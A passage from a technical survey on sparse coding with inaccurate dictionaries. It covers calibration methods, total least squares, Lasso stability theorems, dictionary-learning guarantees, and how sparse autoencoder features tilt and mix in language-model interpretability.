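Here μ is the largest magnitude of any entry of √d B, and it equals 1 if the columns of B are Fourier tones of length 1. A similar result holds for randomly chosen rows of a Fourier matrix. With Gaussian measurements and noise of length at most η, the error in X is at most (C₀ + C₁√(qk))η.

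Apart from logarithms, the requirement grows with the product qk. The number of free unknowns is only q + k − 1:

| q | k | Free unknowns | Product qk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 5 | 9 | 25 |
| 8 | 8 | 15 | 64 |
| 15 | 15 | 29 | 225 |

Simulations show the same dependence on the product qk. With 128 measurements, 256 atoms and ten trials for each pair of q and k up to 15, SparseLift worked well when qk was below about 70. In a second experiment with 512 atoms, the minimum number of measurements needed was nearly proportional to qk.

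This limitation comes from the method rather than the problem itself. *Parametric Bilinear Generalized Approximate Message Passing* (2015) repeats the first test with an algorithm that passes probability estimates back and forth between the unknowns. The algorithm succeeded over a much larger range, apparently whenever the number of measurements exceeded some multiple of q + k. *Bilinear Recovery using Adaptive Vector-AMP* (2018) reports similar performance for a related algorithm.

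Ling and Strohmer also simulated a circular array of 64 antennas receiving three fully correlated signals from −10, 5 and 20 degrees. Four numbers determined the gains, and SparseLift had one snapshot with noise at about 6 percent of the signal's amplitude. It found the three directions quite accurately, although the array does not meet the theorem's conditions. All three directions lay on the one-degree grid, so the test did not combine unknown gains with off-grid directions.

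### Descending without lifting

Lifting also increases the number of unknowns, from 184 to 720 for Ling and Strohmer's array. Cambareri and Jacques (2016), in *Through the Haze*, work with the gains and the signal directly. In their setup, the signal and the gains stay fixed while the matrix changes from snapshot to snapshot, as when a programmable mask scrambles the light reaching a camera.

Their algorithm starts with all gains equal to 1. For the signal, it starts with the average of Aᵀx over the snapshots, suitably scaled, which on average equals the true signal. It then repeatedly adjusts both to reduce the squared misfit, while keeping the gains within a known distance of 1 and their average at 1. The problem is not convex, but Cambareri and Jacques prove that the iteration converges to the exact solution if the gains do not vary too much and the total number of readings is at least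 on the order of

(d + m) log²(d(p + m))

where p is the number of snapshots and m the dimension of the signal. Apart from logarithms, this is proportional to the number of unknowns. For 64 sensors and a signal of dimension 256, the sum is 320. According to Cambareri and Jacques, Ling and Strohmer's guarantee for the same case grows with the product, which is 16,384.

The theorem does not cover finding the support, however. It assumes that the signal either is unstructured or lies in a known subspace, and for a sparse code, knowing the subspace amounts to knowing which atoms are active. Cambareri and Jacques leave the analysis of sparse signals to later work.

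### An unknown error in every entry

If every entry of the dictionary may be wrong independently, there is no small set of gains to estimate. Total least squares handles this by looking for the smallest correction to both the dictionary and the data that makes them agree. Zhu, Leus and Giannakis (2010), in *Sparsity-Cognizant Total Least-Squares for Perturbed Compressive Sampling*, add an ℓ1 penalty and minimise

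‖E‖² + ‖e‖² + λ‖z‖₁, subject to x = (D − E) z + e

where ‖E‖² is the sum of the squared entries of E.

For a fixed code z, the best E and e have a simple formula. Let r = x − D z be the residual. The constraint then requires e − E z = r, and each row of this equation can be treated separately. In row i, the inner product of the unknown vector (E_i, e_i) with (−z, 1) must equal r_i. The shortest vector with this property points along (−z, 1), and its squared length is r_i²/(1 + ‖z‖²). Adding up the rows turns the problem into minimising

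‖x − D z‖²/(1 + ‖z‖²) + λ‖z‖₁

over z alone. The denominator appears because a small error in the dictionary can explain a large residual if the code is large. It plays the same role as the growing tolerance in the matrix uncertainty selector.

The division makes the problem non-convex. In one dimension, with a single atom of length 1 and an observation of 1, the first term is (1 − z)²/(1 + z²). It is 0 at z = 1, 0.4 at z = 3 and 0.8 at z = 10, and it levels off at 1, which a convex function cannot do once it has started to rise.

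In the two-atom dictionary whose first atom is 10 degrees off, the denominator makes λ easier to choose. For the observation (1, 0), the false second atom disappears once λ reaches 0.17. For (10, 0), a λ of 0.04 is enough, so 0.17 gives the correct support for both. For the Lasso with the same scaling of the misfit, the thresholds are 0.29 and 2.9, respectively. However, at λ = 0.17 the denominator method's coefficient for the stronger observation is about 30 percent too small.

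Zhu and colleagues minimise the objective by alternately solving a Lasso problem for the code with E fixed and updating E from the formula above with the code fixed. The objective never increases, and the method converges to a stationary point, which may not be the global minimum. They also give a search that approaches the global minimum but may take far too long on large problems. On a test problem with ten atoms, the alternating method did about as well as this search.

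In 200 trials with 20 measurements, 40 atoms and five nonzero coefficients, sparse total least squares found the support more accurately than the Lasso over a range of moderate λ, but its coefficient error was only slightly lower. A large improvement would be surprising, since 20 measurements cannot determine the 800 errors in the dictionary. The estimated error matrix E is always a multiple of r zᵀ, so it only spreads the residual over the active atoms in proportion to their coefficients.

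The method benefits much more from a known structure in E. In one simulation, the goal was to use four radio receivers to locate a transmitter midway between four grid points. The Lasso returned four transmitters, one at each surrounding point. A structured version of total least squares, which allowed only errors caused by a transmitter lying off the grid points, returned one transmitter. A finer search using its corrections then found the true location.

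### Fourier measurements at the wrong frequencies

In the frequency-grid problem, the signal's frequencies are unknown, whereas in magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) and computed tomography (CT), the scanner may measure the Fourier transform of an image at slightly wrong frequencies. *Signal Recovery in Perturbed Fourier Compressed Sensing* (Malhotra, Pandotra and colleagues, 2017) studies this second problem for images that are sparse in a known basis. Measurement i uses frequency u_i + δ_i, where the user knows u_i and a bound on the size of the error δ_i.

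Like a gain, this frequency error affects one row of the matrix, but it changes the phase of each entry in the row by a different amount, so no single factor can undo it. A first-order approximation is also of little use here, because Malhotra and colleagues found it adequate only for extremely small errors.

Their algorithm alternates between estimating the signal and estimating the frequencies. With the frequencies fixed, it estimates the signal using a square-root version of the Lasso. With the signal fixed, each measurement depends on only one δ_i, so the algorithm can try a list of values for each δ_i separately and keep the one that fits best. The algorithm can settle on a poor solution, so they run it from about ten random starting points and choose the result with the lowest objective value.

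In many scanners, a few parameters determine all the frequency errors. In CT, each projection of the body gives the Fourier transform along one line through the origin. An error in the scanning angle rotates the whole line, so one unknown angle accounts for every error on it. In MRI, a timing delay can have a similar effect. Malhotra and colleagues report results several times better than those of adapted off-grid methods in such cases.

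### Few parameters or many observations

Joint estimation works in these examples because several readings depend on each unknown in the error. SparseLift needs only one snapshot because a few numbers determine all the gains. The inverse-gain method allows a separate gain for every sensor but needs several snapshots taken with the same gains. Unstructured total least squares with a single observation has neither a small set of unknowns nor repeated snapshots, so it can reduce the harm done by E but cannot identify E.

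A learned dictionary does not satisfy the first condition, because its atoms follow no formula. With 2,048 atoms in 512 dimensions, it has about a million entries to correct.

It does satisfy the second condition, because the same dictionary error affects every data vector. Gribonval and colleagues contrast this with basis mismatch, which changes from signal to signal. If 20 atoms are active at a time, each vector provides 512 numbers, of which 20 are needed to determine its own coefficients. By this count, about 2,100 vectors could determine all the entries. The count again leaves out the unknown supports and does not guarantee that an algorithm can find the solution.

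Coding each vector separately with a fixed dictionary cannot benefit from this sharing. Each vector is then the same problem as the single observation in total least squares, with 512 readings and a million possible errors. Using the vectors together means updating the dictionary along with the codes, which is dictionary learning. Gribonval and colleagues describe blind calibration as a simplified case of dictionary learning, and *Self-Calibration and Bilinear Inverse Problems via Linear Least Squares* (2016) makes the same connection for gains shared by many snapshots.

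## Codes computed from a dictionary that is still being learned

Dictionary learning usually alternates between computing a sparse code for each data vector from the current dictionary and adjusting the dictionary to fit the data better with those codes fixed. The codes in every round therefore come from an unfinished dictionary, and if their supports are wrong, the next update can pull an atom towards data that the atom did not help to produce. A proof that such an algorithm works needs a limit on how wrong the dictionary may be. Guarantees that hold for every data vector allow only tiny errors, while guarantees for random codes allow errors of several degrees.

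### The margin of the inactive atoms

In *On the Sample Complexity of Predictive Sparse Coding*, Mehta and Gray (2012) studied classifiers that take Lasso codes as input. To predict how such a classifier performs on new data, they needed to know how much a code can change when the dictionary changes slightly.

Their condition comes from a property of the Lasso solution. Let r = x − D ẑ be the residual. Every active atom has an inner product with r of magnitude exactly λ, and every inactive atom has one of magnitude at most λ. The difference

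λ − |⟨d_j, r⟩|

therefore measures how far atom j is from becoming active. Now choose a number s, at least as large as the number of active atoms, and set aside the s atoms with the smallest differences. The smallest difference among the remaining atoms is the s-margin, τ. Choosing s slightly larger than the number of active atoms helps when an inactive atom is almost at the limit.

The theorem also uses the s-incoherence μ_s, which is the square of the smallest singular value across all groups of s atoms. It should be large, unlike coherence. It is 1 for perpendicular atoms of length 1, and 0 if some group of s atoms is linearly dependent.

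Mehta and Gray's Sparse Coding Stability Theorem compares the Lasso codes of one data vector, of length at most 1, in two dictionaries whose difference has spectral norm at most ε. If

ε ≤ τ²λ/43

then every atom outside the group of s stays inactive, and the code changes by at most 3ε√s/(λμ_s). For λ = 0.1 and τ = 0.05, the permitted ε is about 6 × 10⁻⁶. No single atom may then be off by more than about 0.0003 degrees.

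The condition involves τ squared because the proof bounds the squared distance between the two codes' reconstructions. Mehta and Gray first show that the minimum of the Lasso objective changes by at most ε/λ, and from this they derive a bound of 26ε/λ on the squared distance. The distance itself can therefore grow like √ε, since a small difference in the objective near its minimum allows a much larger difference in the reconstruction. A shift in the reconstruction can change an inactive atom's inner product with the residual by the same amount, so the shift must stay below τ. In the example, the bound on the shift is 0.039, which is most of the margin of 0.05.

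This theorem limits false atoms to the group of s, but it does not rule out that an active atom is missed.

### When the support cannot change

Mehta and Gray's second theorem guarantees an identical support under stricter conditions. Every active coefficient must exceed τ in magnitude, and every inactive atom must have a margin above τ, with no extra atoms set aside. With s active atoms, the permitted error is

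ε ≤ τμ_s / ((s + μ_s)/λ + √s + μ_s)

For the same λ and τ, with s = 10 and μ_s = 0.5, this limit is about 2 × 10⁻⁴, which is 40 times the first. The improvement comes from the limit now being linear in τ.

The proof guesses the new code and checks that it is correct. Suppose the perturbed dictionary D̃ gives a code with the same support and signs as before, so that only the active coefficients change, from α to α + Δ. The Lasso's condition on the active atoms then becomes a set of s linear equations,

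D̃_Sᵀ(x − D̃_S(α + Δ)) = λ sign(α)

where D̃_S contains only the active atoms. Solving for Δ gives

‖Δ‖ ≤ (ε/μ_s)(√s/λ + 1)

The guess is right if it passes two checks. No coefficient may change sign, which holds if ‖Δ‖ is below τ. In the example it is at most 0.015. In addition, no inactive atom may reach an inner product of λ with the new residual. The change in the dictionary and the shift Δ together raise these inner products by at most

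ε((s/λ + √s)/μ_s + 1/λ + 1)

Requiring this to be at most τ gives the limit on ε. The second check is harder to pass, because a change in any active coefficient can affect the inner products of all the inactive atoms.

Both factors in s/λ are pessimistic. The factor 1/λ, here 10, bounds the length of the code, but a signal of length 1 made from nearly perpendicular atoms has a code of length about 1. The factor s allows for active atoms that all point in nearly the same direction.

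The two-atom example shows how much room the bounds leave. Take perpendicular true atoms, the observation (1, 0) and λ = 0.1, and tilt the first atom towards the second:

| Condition | Largest tilt without a false atom |
|---|---|
| First theorem | 0.0013° |
| Second theorem | 0.26° |
| Direct calculation | 6.4° |

Mehta and Gray themselves consider the first limit much too strict and conjecture that the permitted error should be proportional to the margin rather than to its square.

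### Margins in real data

Mehta and Gray tested whether real codes have usable margins by training dictionaries of 50 to 400 atoms on two collections of handwritten digits, USPS and MNIST. The task was to distinguish the digit 4 from all others. For three values of λ, they computed the smallest margin over all training images. This margin was clearly positive once s slightly exceeded the largest number of active atoms in any code.

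Even with a positive margin, the theorem may be too restrictive to be useful. A margin cannot exceed λ, so the first theorem applies only to errors of at most λ³/43. Their guarantee for classifiers also requires more than 387/(τ²λ) training examples, which is about 1.5 million for λ = 0.1 and τ = 0.05. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so even with the largest possible margin, the guarantee can apply to it only if λ is above about 0.19.

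By contrast, the minimum of the Lasso objective changes only slightly regardless of the margin, so someone who monitors only this loss during training can miss large changes in which atoms are active.

### Errors in the data as well as the dictionary

Sulam, Muthukumar and Arora (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding*, extended the analysis to data that an attacker has altered by a vector of length up to ν. They compare the codes of the same altered vector in two dictionaries, using the margin of the unaltered vector, which they call the encoder gap. The codes differ by at most

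(1 + ν)² × 3ε√s/(2λ(1 − δ))

where δ is the restricted isometry constant for s-sparse codes. This requires

τ ≥ 2ν + √ε (5(1 + ν)/√λ + 2(1 + ν)/λ + 2)

For λ = 0.1 and τ = 0.05, the permitted ε is about 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ without an attack, somewhat less than in Mehta and Gray's theorem. An alteration of length 0.01 uses up 0.02 of the margin, which reduces the permitted ε to 0.6 × 10⁻⁶.

Sulam and colleagues show that if the dictionary stays fixed and the data change by ν, the code changes by at most ν/√(1 − δ), as long as ν is below τ/2. With a margin τ of 0.05, the data can therefore change by up to 0.025, which is thousands of times the permitted error in the dictionary.

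The difference is largely geometric. The Lasso residual is the closest point to x in the convex region of vectors whose inner product with every atom is at most λ in magnitude. If x moves by ν, the closest point moves by at most ν. Changing the dictionary instead moves the faces of the region, and where faces meet at a shallow angle, the closest point can move much further than the faces do.

Sulam and colleagues also found positive gaps for synthetic sparse signals, MNIST digits and the small colour photographs in CIFAR. The gap grows with λ and s, but a larger λ makes the codes less expressive, which can hurt the classifier, and a larger s brings δ closer to 1.

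### Codes with random signs

A learning algorithm starts far outside the range of these theorems. *Simple, Efficient, and Neural Algorithms for Sparse Coding* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2015) covers a much larger range by assuming that the codes are random. It also replaces the Lasso with a simpler coding step, because the Lasso solution has no formula in terms of the dictionary and is hard to analyse when the dictionary is wrong.

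Their coding step computes the inner product of x with every learned atom and keeps those above C/2 in magnitude, where C is the smallest magnitude an active coefficient can have. For atom i, the inner product is

⟨d_i, x⟩ = ⟨d_i, d*_i⟩ z*_i + Z_i, with Z_i = Σ ⟨d_i, d*_j⟩ z*_j over j ≠ i

If each learned atom lies within distance η of its true counterpart, the first term is at least 1 − η²/2 times the true coefficient. The step finds the right support and signs if the interference Z_i stays below roughly C/2 for every atom.

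Suppose the true atoms are perpendicular and the k active coefficients are all 1 or −1, so the threshold is ½. Each active atom then contributes plus or minus its inner product with the error d_i − d*_i, and the squares of these inner products sum to at most η². If every contribution has the same sign, the total can reach η√k. If the signs are random and independent, most of the contributions cancel, and the standard deviation of the total is at most η for any k.

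A standard tail bound turns this into a probability. The chance that Z_i exceeds ½ in magnitude is at most 2 exp(−1/(8η²)). The table gives the largest η for which thresholding works with any signs, and the largest for which it fails on fewer than about 1 percent of data vectors with random signs and a million atoms:

| Active atoms | Any signs | Random signs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 (2.9°) | 0.08 (4.6°) |
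| 1,000 | 0.016 (0.9°) | 0.08 (4.6°) |
| 10,000 | 0.005 (0.3°) | 0.08 (4.6°) |

Random signs help only when about 40 or more atoms are active, because with fewer, the limit that holds for any signs is looser. The limit for random signs depends little on the size of the dictionary. It is 0.09 for 10,000 atoms and 0.08 for a million.

Arora and colleagues prove the general version, in which the true atoms may overlap and the coefficients may vary. Thresholding finds all the signs with high probability if η is at most a small constant divided by √(log m), where m is the number of atoms. Their full learning algorithm needs the stricter limit of a small constant divided by log d, where d is the dimension of the data. They do not specify the constants.

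Random signs only partly explain the gap between these limits and those of Mehta and Gray. Arora and colleagues also assume that no active coefficient is smaller than C. The threshold then lies midway between the active and inactive atoms, so every atom has a large margin by assumption. Their result holds with high probability, which allows the step to fail on occasional vectors. Mehta and Gray assume nothing about how the data arose, and their result holds for every vector that has the required margin.

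### How correct signs improve the dictionary

Once the coefficients' signs are right, the next update can shrink the dictionary error. To update atom i, Arora and colleagues multiply each residual by the sign of atom i's coefficient, or by zero if the atom is inactive, and average over the data. They then add a multiple of this average to the atom.

In the two-atom dictionary, let the first learned atom be 10 degrees off, at (0.985, 0.174), and let the data be (1, 0) and (−1, 0) equally often. The coefficients are 0.985 and −0.985, and the residuals are (0.030, −0.171) and (−0.030, 0.171). The residuals average to zero, but multiplying each by the sign of its coefficient makes both equal to (0.030, −0.171), which points from the learned atom towards the true one. Adding half of this vector to the learned atom gives (1.000, 0.088), which is 5 degrees off.

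If the second atom is also active with a random sign, its effect on the first atom's update cancels in the average. This cancellation depends on the code having the correct signs. If the code gives the first atom the wrong sign on some vectors, those vectors push the atom away from its true direction.

Arora and colleagues prove that repeating the two steps reduces the error geometrically until each atom is within a constant times √(k/d) of the true atom. The remaining error arises because thresholding uses the raw inner products as coefficients. Even with the true dictionary, each active atom's coefficient then includes a small contribution from every other active atom that overlaps with it, so the residual is not zero. A modified algorithm removes almost all of this error by making the other atoms perpendicular to the one it is updating.

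The algorithm still needs a starting dictionary within the limit. To construct one, Arora and colleagues take two data vectors, u and v, and weight each further vector x by ⟨x, u⟩⟨x, v⟩. If u and v share exactly one active atom, vectors containing that atom get large weights, and the direction in which the weighted data vary most is close to the atom. In practice, people usually start from random atoms or data vectors. This often works, but Arora and colleagues could not explain why.

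### From dictionary error to coefficient error

Agarwal, Anandkumar and colleagues (2013) analysed a method closer to common practice in *Learning Sparsely Used Overcomplete Dictionaries via Alternating Minimization*. The method alternates between computing the codes by ℓ1 minimisation and refitting the dictionary by least squares. They prove that it converges geometrically to the true dictionary and codes from a starting error of order 1/k², where k is the number of active atoms. Ignoring constants, this error is 0.01 for 10 active atoms and 0.0001 for 100.

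If each atom is off by at most η, the error term E z* has length at most kη times the largest coefficient. A stability bound like the one Herman and Strohmer proved for basis pursuit then limits the coefficient error to a constant multiple of kη. For this bound to keep the error below the smallest active coefficient, η must shrink at least as fast as 1/k. Agarwal and colleagues' starting condition is stricter by another factor of k.

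*NOODL* (Rambhatla, Li and Haupt, 2019) combined the larger starting range with exact recovery. Because any remaining dictionary error can still cause errors in the support, its algorithm, also called NOODL, improves the dictionary and the codes together. It starts with the same thresholding step as Arora and colleagues, then refines the coefficients by iterative hard thresholding, with a step size and threshold chosen to preserve the correct signs. It uses the refined coefficients to update the dictionary.

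After enough refinement, the error of each active coefficient depends only on the dictionary error. With high probability, it is at most a constant times

√(kη)

The coefficient error is usually much smaller than this bound. The error is a sum of random terms, and its standard deviation is at most about η√k. Rambhatla and colleagues use the larger value √(kη) so that the probability of exceeding it falls exponentially in 1/η. For k = 10 and η = 0.01, ignoring constants, the typical error is 0.03 and the bound is 0.32.

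The dictionary can keep improving because the coefficient error goes to zero as the dictionary error does. Each round reduces the squared error of each atom by at least a fixed factor. The bound on the coefficient error falls more slowly, shrinking by a factor of 10 when the atoms become 100 times more accurate.

| Coding step | Permitted starting error | Remaining dictionary error |
|---|---|---|
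| ℓ1 minimisation | Order 1/k² | None |
| One threshold | Order 1/log d | Order √(k/d) |
| Threshold and refinement | Order 1/log d | None |

Removing the remaining error requires more data. Ignoring logarithmic factors, NOODL's guarantee needs on the order of mk² fresh vectors per round, compared with mk for the single threshold.

Rambhatla and colleagues tested the algorithms on synthetic data with 1,000 dimensions and 1,500 atoms, using 5,000 vectors per round. With 10, 20 or 50 active atoms, both algorithms by Arora and colleagues stopped improving while their error was still significant. NOODL kept converging at a geometric rate, and the researchers stopped it once the dictionary error was below 10⁻¹⁰. It also worked with 100 active atoms, although the theory covers fewer than √1,000, or about 32.

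In a smaller test with 100 dimensions and three active atoms, the starting error was 2/log 100, which is 0.43 with natural logarithms, or an angle of about 25 degrees. NOODL recovered the dictionary when each round used about as many vectors as there were atoms, far fewer than the theorem requires. The proof covers only noiseless data, though Rambhatla and colleagues expect it to extend to sufficiently weak noise.

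### What positive, correlated features violate

The guarantees for thresholding and NOODL rest on the same model of the data:

- **Incoherence.** The true atoms barely overlap, with a coherence of at most a logarithmic factor times 1/√d.
- **Very sparse codes.** The number of active atoms, multiplied by the coherence, is below a small constant divided by log d.
- **Spread-out supports.** All atoms are active about equally often, and any two are active together about as often as if they were independent.
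- **Random signs.** Active coefficients average zero and are independent of one another.
- **No small coefficients.** Every active coefficient is at least C in magnitude.

Sparse autoencoders usually produce non-negative codes. If the underlying features are also non-negative, the assumption of random signs fails, and interference can add up instead of cancelling. In the OMP example with 50 active atoms and overlaps of 0.01, random signs kept an inactive atom's inner product with the data to about 0.07. With only positive signs, it would be about 0.5, which reaches the threshold.

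Positive coefficients also disturb the dictionary update. Even with the true dictionary, thresholding leaves a residual with one term for each ordered pair of overlapping active atoms. When the algorithm updates one atom, random signs cancel every term except those that involve that atom's own coefficient. With 10 active atoms, random signs leave 9 of the 90 terms, while all 90 remain if every coefficient is positive. NOODL's refinement would remove this residual at the true dictionary whatever the signs, but its convergence proof still assumes random signs.

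Supports can still be correct when features are positive. The limit η < 1/(2√k) holds for any signs and still allows errors of about 9 degrees for 10 active atoms, if the true atoms are perpendicular and the coefficients are equal. Arora and colleagues also state that they can relax most of their assumptions if the codes are sparser.

Features that vary continuously in strength can have activations below the lower limit C. Rambhatla and colleagues expect similar results if such activations are extremely rare. Otherwise, thresholding misses them even with a perfect dictionary.

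Correlated features violate the assumption about supports. Arora and colleagues' bound on the error that thresholding leaves in an atom is proportional to the highest probability of any other single atom being active when this one is. If the atoms are nearly independent, that probability is about k/m, so the bound is small, but if another atom is active half the times this one is, the bound is too large to guarantee progress.

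In the extreme case, two atoms are always active together, and the data may then contain nothing that separates them. Suppose the true atoms are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and both learned atoms are turned by 10 degrees in the same direction. The learned atoms still reproduce every combination of the true atoms exactly, so the residual is zero and the update doesn't change them. An ℓ1 penalty can increase the error, because it favours atoms that represent the data with smaller coefficients. For the observation (1, 1), the coefficients add up to 2 with the true atoms, 1.97 with the turned atoms, and 1.41 with a single atom pointing along (1, 1), so the penalty favours merging the two features into one atom.

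## A learned feature direction that is off by a known angle

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its dictionary from a neural network's activations, so its atoms are usually off from the network's true features by some angle. The harm this causes depends on the error's direction as well as its size.

### How an SAE computes a code

An SAE encodes an activation vector x in one pass:

ẑ = σ( W(x − b) + c )

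W has one row for each atom, b and c are learned offsets called biases, and σ sets small or negative entries to zero. Researchers call each entry of ẑ a latent, and a latent fires when it is nonzero. The decoder then reconstructs the vector as

x̂ = D ẑ + b

where the columns of D are the learned atoms.

If σ is a ReLU, it only sets negative entries to zero, so training needs a penalty to make the codes sparse. The loss is ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖ẑ‖₁. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) explain in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* that the atoms must keep length 1 during training. Otherwise, smaller codes with longer atoms would reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction. A JumpReLU gives each latent its own positive threshold. TopK keeps only the k largest entries and needs no penalty, and BatchTopK keeps the largest entries across a batch of vectors.

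A ReLU encoder computes each latent separately, from a single weighted sum. If the rows of W equal the atoms and the biases act as thresholds, this is almost the thresholding step that Arora and colleagues analysed. The Lasso and OMP instead compute a residual and use it to revise the code.

### One feature and one tilted atom

Suppose a single feature is active, so that x = z d*, where d* is the true atom, with length 1, and z is positive. The learned atom d also has length 1 and lies at an angle θ to d*. The best coefficient for d is its inner product with x, z cos θ, which leaves a residual of length z sin θ.

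| Cosine similarity | Angle | Coefficient for z = 1 | Length of residual | Squared length unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 8° | 0.99 | 0.14 | 2% |
| 0.93 | 22° | 0.93 | 0.37 | 14% |
| 0.90 | 26° | 0.90 | 0.44 | 19% |
| 0.33 | 71° | 0.33 | 0.94 | 89% |

When a learned atom has a cosine of 0.93 with the true feature, the residual is more than a third as long as the signal. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, uses the common rule that a feature counts as recovered at a cosine of 0.90, which allows a residual of 44 percent of the signal's length. An atom with a cosine of 0.33 explains only 11 percent of the feature's squared length, even though that cosine is far above chance in 4,096 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.016.

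The residual can switch on another atom. Take the Lasso with non-negative codes. If only d is active, its coefficient is z cos θ − λ and the residual is

r = z sin θ v + λ d

where v is the unit vector perpendicular to d in the plane of d and d*. Another atom a becomes active when its inner product with r exceeds λ, that is, when

z sin θ ⟨a, v⟩ > λ(1 − ⟨a, d⟩)

For a cosine of 0.93 and an atom pointing exactly along v, this happens once z exceeds 2.7λ.

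With non-negative codes, the direction in which an atom leans also matters. In the two-atom example, the first atom leans 10 degrees towards the second. The second atom's false coefficient was negative, so with non-negative codes it stays at zero for every λ. If the first atom leans 10 degrees away from the second instead, at (0.985, −0.174), the second becomes active whenever λ is below 0.146z.

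A first atom that tilts towards the second causes a different error in an SAE. Suppose only the second feature is active, so x = (0, 1), and the first encoder row equals the tilted atom. The first latent's pre-activation is then 0.174, so it fires unless its threshold is higher. The Lasso sets the first coefficient to zero because the second atom already accounts for the vector.

### Two errors of equal angle

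To see what happens when many features are active, write the learned atom as

d = cos θ d* + sin θ u

where u has length 1 and is perpendicular to d*. Let the encoder row equal d, and let the other active features have coefficients z_j and atoms d*_j. If the true atoms are perpendicular, the encoder reads

⟨d, x⟩ = z cos θ + sin θ Σ z_j ⟨u, d*_j⟩

Overlapping true atoms would add further interference, which even a perfect atom would pick up.

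In this example, there are 4,096 dimensions, the cosine is 0.93 (so the sine is about 0.37), and 50 other features are active with coefficient 1. If the error direction u is random, its inner product with each of those features has a typical size of 1/64 and a random sign. The contributions partly cancel, and their sum typically has size 0.37 × √50/64, or about 0.04. If u instead points exactly at one of the other features, the reading shifts by 0.37 every time that feature fires. A random error would need about 4,096 active features to cause as large a shift.

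With a threshold of 0.2, the random error causes a false activation in fewer than one vector in a million, while the directed error causes one whenever the other feature fires alone. If the intended feature is active in 1 percent of vectors and the other feature is independently active in 10 percent, only about 9 percent of the vectors that activate the latent contain the intended feature.

Raising the threshold to 0.4 removes these false activations, but the latent then stays off when the intended feature is active alone with a coefficient below 0.43. If the atom is tilted away from the other feature, the shift is negative. A coefficient of 3 on the other feature then lowers the reading for the intended one from 0.93 to −0.17, so the latent stays off.

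### Hedging

Training tends to remove random errors because they generally do not help reconstruction, but a tilt towards a correlated feature can lower the loss. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) call this hedging and demonstrate it with a one-latent SAE and data containing two perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. The latent learned feature 1, which was active in a quarter of the vectors, but it also mixed in part of feature 2 whenever the two features were correlated.

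A short calculation predicts the sign of the mixing. If the latent only signals whether feature 1 is active, the best reconstruction of feature 2 is its probability given that signal. The decoder bias can supply the probability that applies when the latent is off. The atom has to supply the difference:

| Relation between the features | Chance of feature 2 when 1 is active | When 1 is inactive | Difference | Mixing in the trained atom |
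|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | None |
| Feature 2 requires feature 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | Positive |
| Positively correlated | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Positive with a weak penalty |
| Negatively correlated | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | Negative |

When feature 2 required feature 1, feature 2's component in both the encoder row and the atom was about a quarter of feature 1's, a tilt of about 14 degrees. A stronger sparsity penalty removed the mixing only for positively correlated features, where mixing makes the latent fire more often. With two latents, the SAE learned both features correctly in the two correlated cases.

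The true features of a language model are unknown, so Chanin and colleagues used an indirect test on Gemma-2-2b. They added 64 latents to a trained SAE, continued training it alongside an unextended copy, and compared the old atoms in the two SAEs. An old atom that had contained part of a feature should lose that part once the feature has its own latent. The old atoms differed more along the directions of the new atoms than along random directions. This effect was much larger for SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was still above zero at 65,536.

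Random directions are a lenient baseline because both atoms and training noise may favour the directions in which activations vary most. A small positive value is therefore weak evidence of hedging, and the steep dependence on width is stronger evidence.

In one case examined closely, a new latent fired on style sheets in web pages. The old atom that lost the most of the new latent's direction belonged to a latent for "rel", an HTML attribute that pages use to link style sheets.

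### Too few active latents

An SAE with enough latents can still mix features if too few latents are allowed to fire at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this in *Sparse but Wrong* (2026) with five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions. Each feature was active 40 percent of the time, so two were active on average. Feature 0 had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the others, which were uncorrelated with one another.

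A BatchTopK SAE that allowed two active latents on average learned all five features. Another SAE started from the correct dictionary but allowed only 1.8, and training moved it away from the correct solution. The atoms for features 1 to 4 each gained a positive component of feature 0 but no component of one another. The feature 0 component was negative when the correlation was −0.4, and the atoms did not mix when there was no correlation.

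A larger test used 50 features with random correlations in 100 dimensions, with 11 active on average. Allowing 5 active latents damaged every latent, while allowing 18 damaged some and left many correct. At 5 active latents, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true dictionary under the same limit. A researcher who compared dictionaries by reconstruction error at equal sparsity would therefore reject the true one.

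Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of this error if some vectors contain more active features than the SAE may use. The proof assumes perpendicular features, TopK selection, encoder rows equal to the atoms and no biases. Suppose we tilt atom i by a small amount ε towards feature j. The squared error falls by about 2ε z_i z_j on vectors where latent i fires and feature j is active but TopK leaves out its latent. On all other vectors the error rises only in proportion to ε², so a small enough tilt reduces the total error.

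The same model gives the best size of the tilt. Suppose all coefficients are 1, and feature j is crowded out in a share p of the vectors on which latent i fires and absent from the rest. The squared error is then smallest at an angle φ with

tan 2φ = 2p/(1 − p)

The best tilt is 6 degrees for p = 0.1 and 22 degrees for p = 0.32. The 22-degree tilt gives the cosine of 0.93 used above.

The theorem does not explain the negative mixing, because without biases the error always falls when the atom tilts towards the other feature. The trained SAEs have biases, which can absorb a feature's average. This probably explains why the mixing in the experiments had the same sign as the correlation and disappeared when the features were uncorrelated.

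Correcting the limit later may not repair the dictionary. In experiments, raising the limit from 2 to the correct 11 during training left many atoms wrong, but lowering it from 20 to 11 gave the correct features.

Tilts shared by several atoms can be detected from the learned dictionary alone. If the true atoms are perpendicular and two learned atoms both tilt by θ towards the same third feature, the inner product of the learned atoms is sin² θ, or 0.135 for a cosine of 0.93. The average magnitude for random directions in 4,096 dimensions is only about 0.01. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso average the absolute cosine over all pairs of atoms, and in their synthetic data this average was lowest at the correct number of active latents. This measure would miss atoms that each tilt towards a different feature.

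On Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, the average rose sharply when fewer than about 200 latents were active. Detecting a single concept from a few latents also worked best with about 200 active. Most public SAEs that the researchers checked use fewer than 100 active latents. The curve for one Gemma layer had a long flat stretch, so the method is better at ruling out low numbers of active latents than at finding the best number.

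### Absorption

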